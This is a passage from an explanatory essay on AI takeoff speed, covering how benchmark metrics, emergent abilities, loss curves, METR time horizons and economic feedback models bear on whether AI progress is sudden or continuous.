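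Another participant argued in 2022 that even the most successful startups do not grow suddenly by the standards of the world economy, since none had reached a value of a trillion dollars in less than a decade. Facebook had taken 17 years. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, also fell short, with a valuation of $500 billion in a share sale in October 2025. Anthropic, founded in 2021, reached $380 billion in February 2026, about halfway through its first decade. The old record is therefore now a poor guide to how fast an AI company can grow. However, neither company was still a small group at those valuations, and the amounts they raised support the argument that success in AI attracts huge investment.

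### The collider analogy

Christiano's critic objected more generally to estimating an invention's possible effects from the money people spend on it. They imagined a universe in which the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole or destroy the vacuum of space. Its economy could still have developed much as ours has. An economist there could calculate that the collider cost around a hundredth of one per cent of a year's world output, but people would have to study the physics to learn whether it was safe to switch on.

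One participant replied, as Christiano did, that the argument for continuity concerns how fast AI develops, and that a gradual takeoff can still be dangerous. They also argued that AI differs from a collider because nobody would pay for a small black hole, while an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous could earn billions of dollars and customers will pay for less intelligent versions of it.

This is a good reason to treat spending on language models as evidence of how capable they are becoming. The reply is weaker for a method like Byrnes's, whose early versions might have no customers. In that case the critic is right that economic data cannot replace an understanding of the technology, but the analogy gives no reason to think such a method exists.

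### Evidence from small teams and cheap models

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured how often later work cites a paper without also citing the earlier work it built on. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite only the paper, *b* the number that cite both it and its sources, and *c* the number that cite only its sources. Its disruption score is:

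(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

If *a* is 60 and *b* and *c* are both 20, the score is 0.4. A high score suggests the paper has replaced its sources as the starting point for later work, while a negative score suggests it has developed them.

Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew, dropping by about 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software between teams of one and teams of 50. Differences in topic explained only a small part of this, and most of the effect appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams. This supports the claim that a small group may have the decisive idea. It gives much less support to the claim that the group will build the first transformative system, because the influence of small teams' work took longer to appear, if it appeared at all. That delay would give larger organisations time to develop the idea. The score also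 measures citations, so a highly disruptive paper need not have brought any jump in performance.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, seemed to be a more direct example when it released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, and DeepSeek later reported that R1's reasoning training had cost only $294,000. But R1 started from DeepSeek's V3 model, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers cost well over $1 billion. The R1 paper lists about 200 authors.

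DeepSeek's R1 is better evidence that a lead can disappear quickly than that a small group can take the lead. DeepSeek was small compared with Google but much larger than a few people with a graphics card. R1 was also not the first model of its kind, since OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier.

Some much smaller models have also produced striking results. In June 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters (the numbers set during training), compared with hundreds of billions or more in leading language models. The model scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test that requires inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. Its developers credited a brain-inspired design with two connected parts that work at different speeds.

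ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, then examined which parts of the model mattered. Replacing the two-part design with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. Much of the gain came from a loop in which the model repeatedly revised its answer. Most of the performance also came from training on the example grids of the same puzzles it had to solve, so it had learned little it could carry over to other tasks.

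In October 2025, *Less is More*, by Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, kept the loop and simplified the rest. Her model had only 7 million parameters and was trained in a few days on four processors. It scored 40% when ARC Prize tested it, higher than several large language models of the time, though an early version of OpenAI's o3 had already reached 76% in December 2024.

So one researcher with little computation had improved on a new method, which is how the small-group scenario would have to begin. But the model could solve only the kinds of puzzle it had trained on and could not write a sentence. Byrnes could reply that any brain-like method would look unimpressive at this stage. The test of his view is whether such models learn new kinds of task without separate training for each, and ARC Prize's analysis found little sign of that.

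### A jump inside a large company

A few employees of a large AI company could also produce a jump by having the decisive idea and testing it at several scales on the company's own computers. They would not need to attract investors or reveal their results, and the company could apply the new method to its largest training run almost immediately. This would remove most of the obstacles between the idea and the first transformative system. People outside the company might also get less warning than from a startup that had to advertise its progress to raise money.

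The first commenter on Byrnes's essay gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (a common AI processor) would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. The commenter gave about a 10% chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of one at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence. The two events differ in speed and size, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the commenter doubts the small-team scenario while still taking jumps seriously.

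A company that made a two-year advance would have a two-year lead only if its rivals learned nothing from it. Employees move between companies, and rivals can learn where to look just from knowing that a result is possible. OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1, yet its lead over DeepSeek in that kind of model lasted only about four months. A more capable system could give a company a longer lead if the company used it to speed up its own research. How long the lead lasted would then depend on how much the system accelerated that research and whether rivals could copy the method before the gap became too large.

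## How the choice of measure changes the apparent smoothness

Whether a company has made two years of progress at once depends on the choice of measure, because the same improvement can look gradual on one measure and abrupt on another.

Suppose an AI agent works on a 50-step task and fails if it makes a single mistake. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰. Now suppose *p* rises by one percentage point a year, from 90% to 99%.

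| Year | Success per step | Success on the 50-step task | Number of steps the agent completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.5% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 94% | 4.5% | 11 |
| 6 | 96% | 13% | 17 |
| 8 | 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 9 | 99% | 61% | 69 |

Success per step rises in a straight line. Success on the whole task rises by 4 points in the first four years, then by 24 points in the ninth year, which is more than it would gain in five years at the average rate of the first eight. The last column is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, or roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it doubles whenever the error rate halves.

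All three measures are accurate, but they suit different purposes. Success per step is the easiest to extrapolate, while a customer who needs the task done cares about success on the whole task. *p*⁵⁰ never jumps, because a small enough change in *p* always produces a small change in the result. But developers release new models months apart, so a steep rise and a true jump can look the same in the recorded scores.

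Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so they don't follow this formula exactly, but the example still describes a real weakness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observes that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers began arguing about this problem in language models in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. They plotted performance against the scale of the model, not the date. On tasks such as multi-step reasoning, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it.

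Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric might have created these jumps. Many tests gave credit only if the model's whole answer matched the correct one, as in the 50-step example but with tokens (words or parts of words) in place of steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how the jumps became smooth curves when Schaeffer and his colleagues used continuous metrics, such as the probability that the model gives to each correct token. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites a related result, in which an ability that combines several smoothly improving skills appears abruptly because their success rates multiply.

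The reply explained many of the reported jumps, but not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that discontinuities remain under the new metrics for several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

A continuous metric can also measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, where lower is better. The second score is half the first, although neither model is better than chance at identifying the right answer. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly before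 the ability that the test is meant to measure improves at all.

In the same paper, Du and colleagues plot ability against pre-training loss instead of model size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that abilities emerge when loss reaches a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not.

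Schaeffer and colleagues' result is still useful to forecasters. If the probability of the correct answer is climbing while the test score stays at zero, forecasters have a warning they would not get from the score alone. This warning does not reduce the effect of the ability once models have it.

### Many discrete skills under a smooth curve

Loss usually falls smoothly as models get larger and are trained on more data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggested that this smooth curve could be the sum of many sudden changes. In their model, predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

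Number the skills from the most used to the least used, and suppose that text requires skill *k* with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α), where α is a positive constant. Suppose also that a missing skill adds the same amount of loss each time the text requires it. After a network has learned the first *n* skills, the loss it could still avoid is proportional to the total frequency of the others:

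Σ 1/*k*^(1+α), summed over all *k* > *n*, ≈ 1/(α*n*^α)

Loss therefore falls as a power of the number of skills. If that number grows in proportion to the size of the network, loss also falls as a power of size, which is roughly what developers observe. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the derivation to training data. Training on the same text again supplies no new rare skills, so a shortage of fresh data can limit *n* even in a very large network.

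If α is 1, doubling the number of skills halves the avoidable loss. Learning the thousandth skill reduces that loss by about 0.1%, too little to notice on a chart, but a task that depends on that skill goes from impossible to possible.

The evidence for this account is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its predictions on simple artificial datasets. They also automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the expected power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the account accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites more direct evidence from work that measured a language model's loss separately for groups of examples and found breakthroughs that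 the average had hidden. This shows that sudden changes can occur under a smooth loss curve, but not that all learning consists of them.

### Repeating the same training run

Most scaling charts show only one training run at each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated each run many times with different random seeds, which determine the network's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers, with 200 runs at each size. The models trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers with 40.

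At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups. Some networks had learned a way of adding that worked on the longer numbers, while the others mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. The results for a single seed across sizes might show a sudden breakthrough or something close to a straight line, depending on the seed.

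Highly successful runs appeared in the distribution suddenly, when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied width instead of depth. Smaller networks apparently lacked the capacity to learn the method. The typical network began to succeed only at a larger size, so a chart of single runs would overstate the minimum size needed for the ability.

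Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the choice of metric had created the groups. They replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and still found two groups.

They found something similar in language models with about 0.5 billion parameters. Because training from scratch repeatedly would have cost too much, they reset the last layers of an existing model, Qwen2.5, and trained it further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

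| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Result across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs score near 0% because they do not give valid answers |
| 10% | One group scores near 0%, another 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All runs score around 25% or more |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the main change was that models learned the answer format. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format consistently from the 10% mixture. The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, and in some other cases groups were visible in loss but not in accuracy. General training loss showed only one group, so a developer watching that loss alone would not have known which models could answer the questions.

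Averaging over runs smooths a curve only if the chance of success changes gradually. In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. When the share of sentences that favoured the correct rule reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near 0% to 80%. Individual runs still scored either 0% or 80–100%.

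An AI company can afford very few runs at its largest size, so it sees individual results rather than the average over many runs. Suppose the chance that a run produces a model with some valuable skill is 10% in one generation, 50% in the next and 90% in the third. The average over many hypothetical runs would rise steadily, but the company's best model would gain the skill all at once, with a 10% chance of this happening in the first generation, 45% in the second and about 41% in the third. Uncertainty about the date of a breakthrough smooths a forecaster's expected trajectory in the same way. Nobody has repeated the largest runs hundreds of times, so it is unknown whether the skills of the largest models depend this much on chance.

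### One test and an index of many

In ARC-AGI-3, a test from ARC Prize, AI systems play small interactive games and have to work out the rules themselves. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September ARC Prize reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

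In percentage points, progress seems to have sped up, from about 7 points a month before July to about 24 points a month afterwards. Progress looks much steadier in odds, the share scored divided by the share missed. The odds roughly tripled each month before July and grew about 2.7-fold a month afterwards. Three scores from two companies cannot show which scale is better. They also don't show whether the ability arrived suddenly, because nobody had measured the earlier trend on this test.

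The score also depends on the harness. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The difference in score between the two harnesses was larger than the gain between July and September.

Over the same period, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index stayed close to its earlier trend. The index combines many benchmarks using the statistical method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The method assumes that a model's expected score is:

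1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that level. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores of many models, so it can compare models that took different tests. As scores on old benchmarks approach 100% and no longer distinguish between models, the comparison relies on harder benchmarks.

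Pooling benchmarks smooths the record partly because each one has limited influence. In a simple average of 40 benchmarks, a 60-point leap on one raises the average by 1.5 points. Epoch's method can also attribute a leap to the benchmark's slope, so the same steady rise in *C* can fit a large jump on one benchmark and a small gain on another. Suppose the index rose by 7 points while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.50% to 62.7%. A slope of 0.83 would fit those two scores exactly. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the same 7 points would take a model from 50% to only 67%.

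Combining benchmarks into one index, as Epoch does, is sensible if the aim is to estimate general capability, since a sharp rise on one test often reflects the test rather than a general improvement. But the index is then smooth partly because of how Epoch defines capability. It shows that whatever the benchmarks have in common has improved steadily, though particular abilities may have changed much faster.

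### Changes of pace

Epoch's index also shows a possible kink. With data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. A later estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year. So the index seems to have sped up once and then roughly kept the new pace.

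Whether this is a kink in capability itself depends on whether a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this isn't true of any existing measure of AI capability. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but a higher benchmark score shows only that a model is better, not by how much. If each point gained after April 2024 represented about half as much improvement as an earlier one, the kink would disappear. The same objection applies to citing the straight stretches of the index as evidence of steady progress.

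OpenAI's loss figures change pace at a different time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on unseen data from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Researchers often use loss as the standard example of smooth improvement, but these figures have a sharp kink when plotted against date.

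In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Epoch's index captures these gains but loss does not, which Pachocki lists among the limitations of loss, according to Mint's *Explained*. As a result, OpenAI's loss chart shows a plateau during the years when progress on Epoch's index sped up.

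Part of the plateau could be an artefact. OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Without a correction, comparisons across the change would be distorted, but not those among later models that divide text the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. OpenAI also says the unseen dataset is small.

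The kink matters more if small reductions in loss bring large new abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open mathematical problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and the later model gave it 47%. Over a passage of 50 tokens, that difference makes the correct text about 100,000 times as probable under the later model.

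Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear at a loss of 0.68–0.70 but does not know which ones. A forecaster could have extrapolated the loss curve correctly and still missed the change in mathematics. Lower loss coincided with better mathematics but did not necessarily cause it, since, as Mowshowitz points out, many aspects of these models were improving at the same time.

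Progress in Anthropic's models also appears to have sped up recently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding, from the company's internal data, that Anthropic's version of Epoch's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that this index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

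The apparent shape of progress depends on which models the analyst includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step up, at Claude Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks only a continuing acceleration fits once models that Anthropic had not released are included. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

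### METR's time horizons

METR tries to measure AI capability in a more meaningful unit than index points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm of human time. The resulting time horizon resembles the last column of the 50-step table, but is measured in minutes instead of steps.

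In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) used 228 tasks. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. The doubling time depends heavily on the years included:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
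| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. A horizon of 320 minutes would grow to a working month for a person (about 167 hours) in 2.7 years at the slower rate and 1.2 years at the faster one.

The fall in doubling time could mean that progress sped up, but the choice of tasks also contributes. When METR changed its task set, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The change of tasks alone made the trend since 2023 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

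The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the 2 to 30 minute range after GPT-4, which probably made the trend look faster but doesn't explain all of the speed-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already beyond that range, and the horizon still grew from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between its release and that of Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every 113 days.

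Some errors affect METR's time horizons much more than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time stays the same. A bias that grows with task length would change the doubling time, for example if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

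Recent horizons are the least reliable because METR ran out of tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those; the other 26 times were estimates. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A sudden doubling above that level would have been hard to distinguish from no change.

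METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

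Results on real work are also lower than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for running models.

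Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters who extrapolate METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He notes that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than those forecasts implied. The choice of 80% affects how fast the growth looks. If the log of the odds of success falls by a constant amount with each doubling of task length, OpenAI's figures imply that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This calculation extends the curve well beyond the two task lengths in OpenAI's figures, so the 80% estimates are especially rough. Still, the same agents could be improving rapidly for users who can tolerate frequent failure and slowly for those who can't.

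### Which measures bear on takeoff

Takeoff speed depends on what AI systems can bring about, so the most relevant measures track success on whole tasks with large effects, such as taking a research project from an idea to a reliable result. A threshold in such a measure may reflect a real threshold in the world. For example, if a company can replace its researchers only once AI does every essential part of their work, scoring each part separately will make the chart smoother without making the replacement more gradual.

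Measuring the parts of a task can still help predict a jump in the whole. In the 50-step example, someone who knew the success rate per step could predict the rise in the ninth year well in advance. But this requires knowing how the parts combine, which nobody knows for many important abilities. OpenAI had detailed records of loss and still did not know beforehand where its models would begin to solve open mathematical problems.

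An index could rise by 15 points a year while a single ability changes very abruptly. Under the formula behind Epoch's index, success on a task with a slope of 2 rises from 5% to 95% within about 3 points, or about ten weeks at that rate. If the task were AI research, this rise could begin a rapid takeoff while the index was still on trend. The slopes of existing benchmarks give some idea of how common such abrupt changes are. If nearly all the slopes are gentle, a forecaster should expect fewer abrupt changes.

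That evidence is weaker for abilities unlike those in the benchmarks. Most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to score, while the work that still limits automated research may depend on judgement about which questions to pursue. METR's evaluation-design task is closer to that kind of work. The models' complete failure on it could mean that their ability to do the separate parts is stuck, or that it is rising steadily towards the point where whole designs start to succeed.

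## How feedback and growth models produce fast but continuous takeoff

If AI systems learn to carry out whole research projects, including projects to improve AI, takeoff could be very fast without a jump in any measure. Their research would improve AI software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that determine how much a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Better software would make the next systems more capable, so they could do more research and improve the software further. Each improvement can be small, and the process still speeds up if each one adds to research capacity faster than it makes the next improvement harder to find.

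### The feedback equation

Growth economists have a standard equation for this, adapted from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *S* be the level of software, *R* the amount of research input, and *g* the growth rate of *S*:

*g* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^−β

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research speeds up progress, and it falls when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves and researchers use up the easier ideas. If β is 1, each doubling of software halves the growth that a fixed amount of research produces.

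While humans do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire people and buy chips. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The equation becomes:

*g* = constant × *S*^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ exceeds β. If they are equal, software grows at a steady exponential rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows as software improves. The value of λ can exceed 1 because better software can make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run.

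The results are very sensitive to λ. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would then take about 7.7 times as long as the first. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before.

| λ, with β = 1 | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
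|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 | No limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

*Times are multiples of the length of the first doubling.*

None of these curves contains a jump. Real software can't improve without limit, so the last column only shows how quickly progress would reach whatever limit exists if it followed the equation.

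Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the limit on the total time is about 15 times the length of the first doubling instead of 7.7 times.

The length of the first doubling matters at least as much. By one common estimate, software efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles every 7.6 months. If full automation of research initially makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes about four weeks. Ten doublings then take about five and a half months with λ = 1.2 and 19 months with λ = 0.8, compared with more than six years at the old pace. So even if each doubling takes longer than the last, software efficiency can still improve a thousandfold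 in less than two years, provided that automation speeds up research enough at the start.

### Estimates of the ratio

When software has been improving at a steady rate, *g* is constant, so growth in research input must have offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This requires λ times the growth rate of research input to equal β times the growth rate of software. We can therefore estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input.

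Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that software efficiency and research input both tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1, the borderline between accelerating and slowing down. They also list other estimates of software progress, and the table shows the ratio each would imply if research input tripled every year.

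| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What it covers | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, at small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, at the largest scale | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 |

The growth of research input is also uncertain. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If total research input only doubled each year, the threefold estimate would imply a ratio of 1.6. It is therefore unclear from this evidence whether the loop accelerates at all.

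Diminishing returns alone do not rule out explosive growth, because a technology can become much harder to improve and still have a high ratio. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, or about four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times in the same period, so the ratio was around 5 doublings of transistors per doubling of research. This did not produce an explosion because the chips did not do the research themselves.

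### Models of AI progress

In 2023 Tom Davidson built equations of this kind into a full model of takeoff for Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. The model's main quantity is "effective compute", which combines the computation in a training run with the quality of the algorithms. Davidson guessed that doing all tasks would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20%. The model projects spending, chips and software. In it, AI speeds up research on chips and software well before it can do every task.

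He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years at the lower rate and two at the higher. In his simulations, AI's help with research made takeoff about 2.5 times as short. These were his probabilities in 2023, on the condition that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff measured by | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
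|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| The same, if training needs far less computation | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Tasks in AI research only | 10% | 30% | 70% |

Davidson warned that the figures were not robust. The first row uses his median guess that training would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and the second uses 10³¹. Takeoff looks slower when measured by research tasks because he expected AI to automate them earlier than the rest of the economy, so the measured period starts sooner.

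The model interpolates between 20% and 100% of tasks, so automation rises gradually with effective compute, without jumps. Davidson still gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year in a continuous scenario. He thought the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% might be much smaller than 10,000-fold. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees perhaps could not do even 20% of human tasks. Making an AI model three times as large, with three times the training data, takes about ten times the computation. If AI needed only that tenfold increase to go from 20% to 100%, and effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, takeoff would last six months.

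Forethought's 2025 papers on a software intelligence explosion have a narrower focus. They examine how far software alone could go, with the number of chips fixed, once AI can do all the research on it. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's model has three main inputs: how much full automation speeds up software progress at first (between 2-fold and 32-fold), the ratio λ/β (between 0.4 and 3.6), and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Software also follows a smooth equation in this model. The only abrupt event is the start of full automation, which causes a kink in a simple run of the model.

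Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two hardware loops in addition to the software loop. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them. These hardware loops can run much further before they reach physical limits, but they depend on factories, so they should start later and move more slowly.

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, includes the rest of the economy. Its inputs cover the cost of chips, the returns to software research and the effective compute needed to automate each share of human work. An imaginary investor with good foresight decides how much output to spend on AI, and the model calculates investment, automation and economic growth together. In its standard runs, growth rises far above historical rates before AI can do every task. The results are smooth because the model assumes that automation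 rises gradually with effective compute and that the investor foresees this and invests early. A model with these assumptions cannot produce the kind of surprise Christiano's critic described.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a model in December 2025 that divides the path into three stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, and finally improves itself far beyond human level. The model produces dates for each milestone from inputs including METR's time horizons and forecasts of computation and staff. The group updates these inputs as evidence arrives, and in April 2026 it estimated that METR's horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, ten more doublings would take about three and a half years, instead of more than five at the average pace since 2019.

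Modellers often run such models thousands of times with different inputs and report the spread of results. Each run is still a smooth curve, so even a wide spread of dates reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, not the possibility of sudden breakthroughs. If progress also comes in random steps, the true uncertainty is wider, and the actual path has jumps that appear in none of the runs.

### Models with random progress

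David Roodman fitted his 2020 model of world output to estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BC. In the model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, because a larger economy supports more inventors, but random shocks constantly push output up and down. Roodman could therefore calculate a range of possible histories, not just a single curve. In the median history, output becomes infinite in 2047, which he took as a sign of instability in the growth process, not as a literal prediction.

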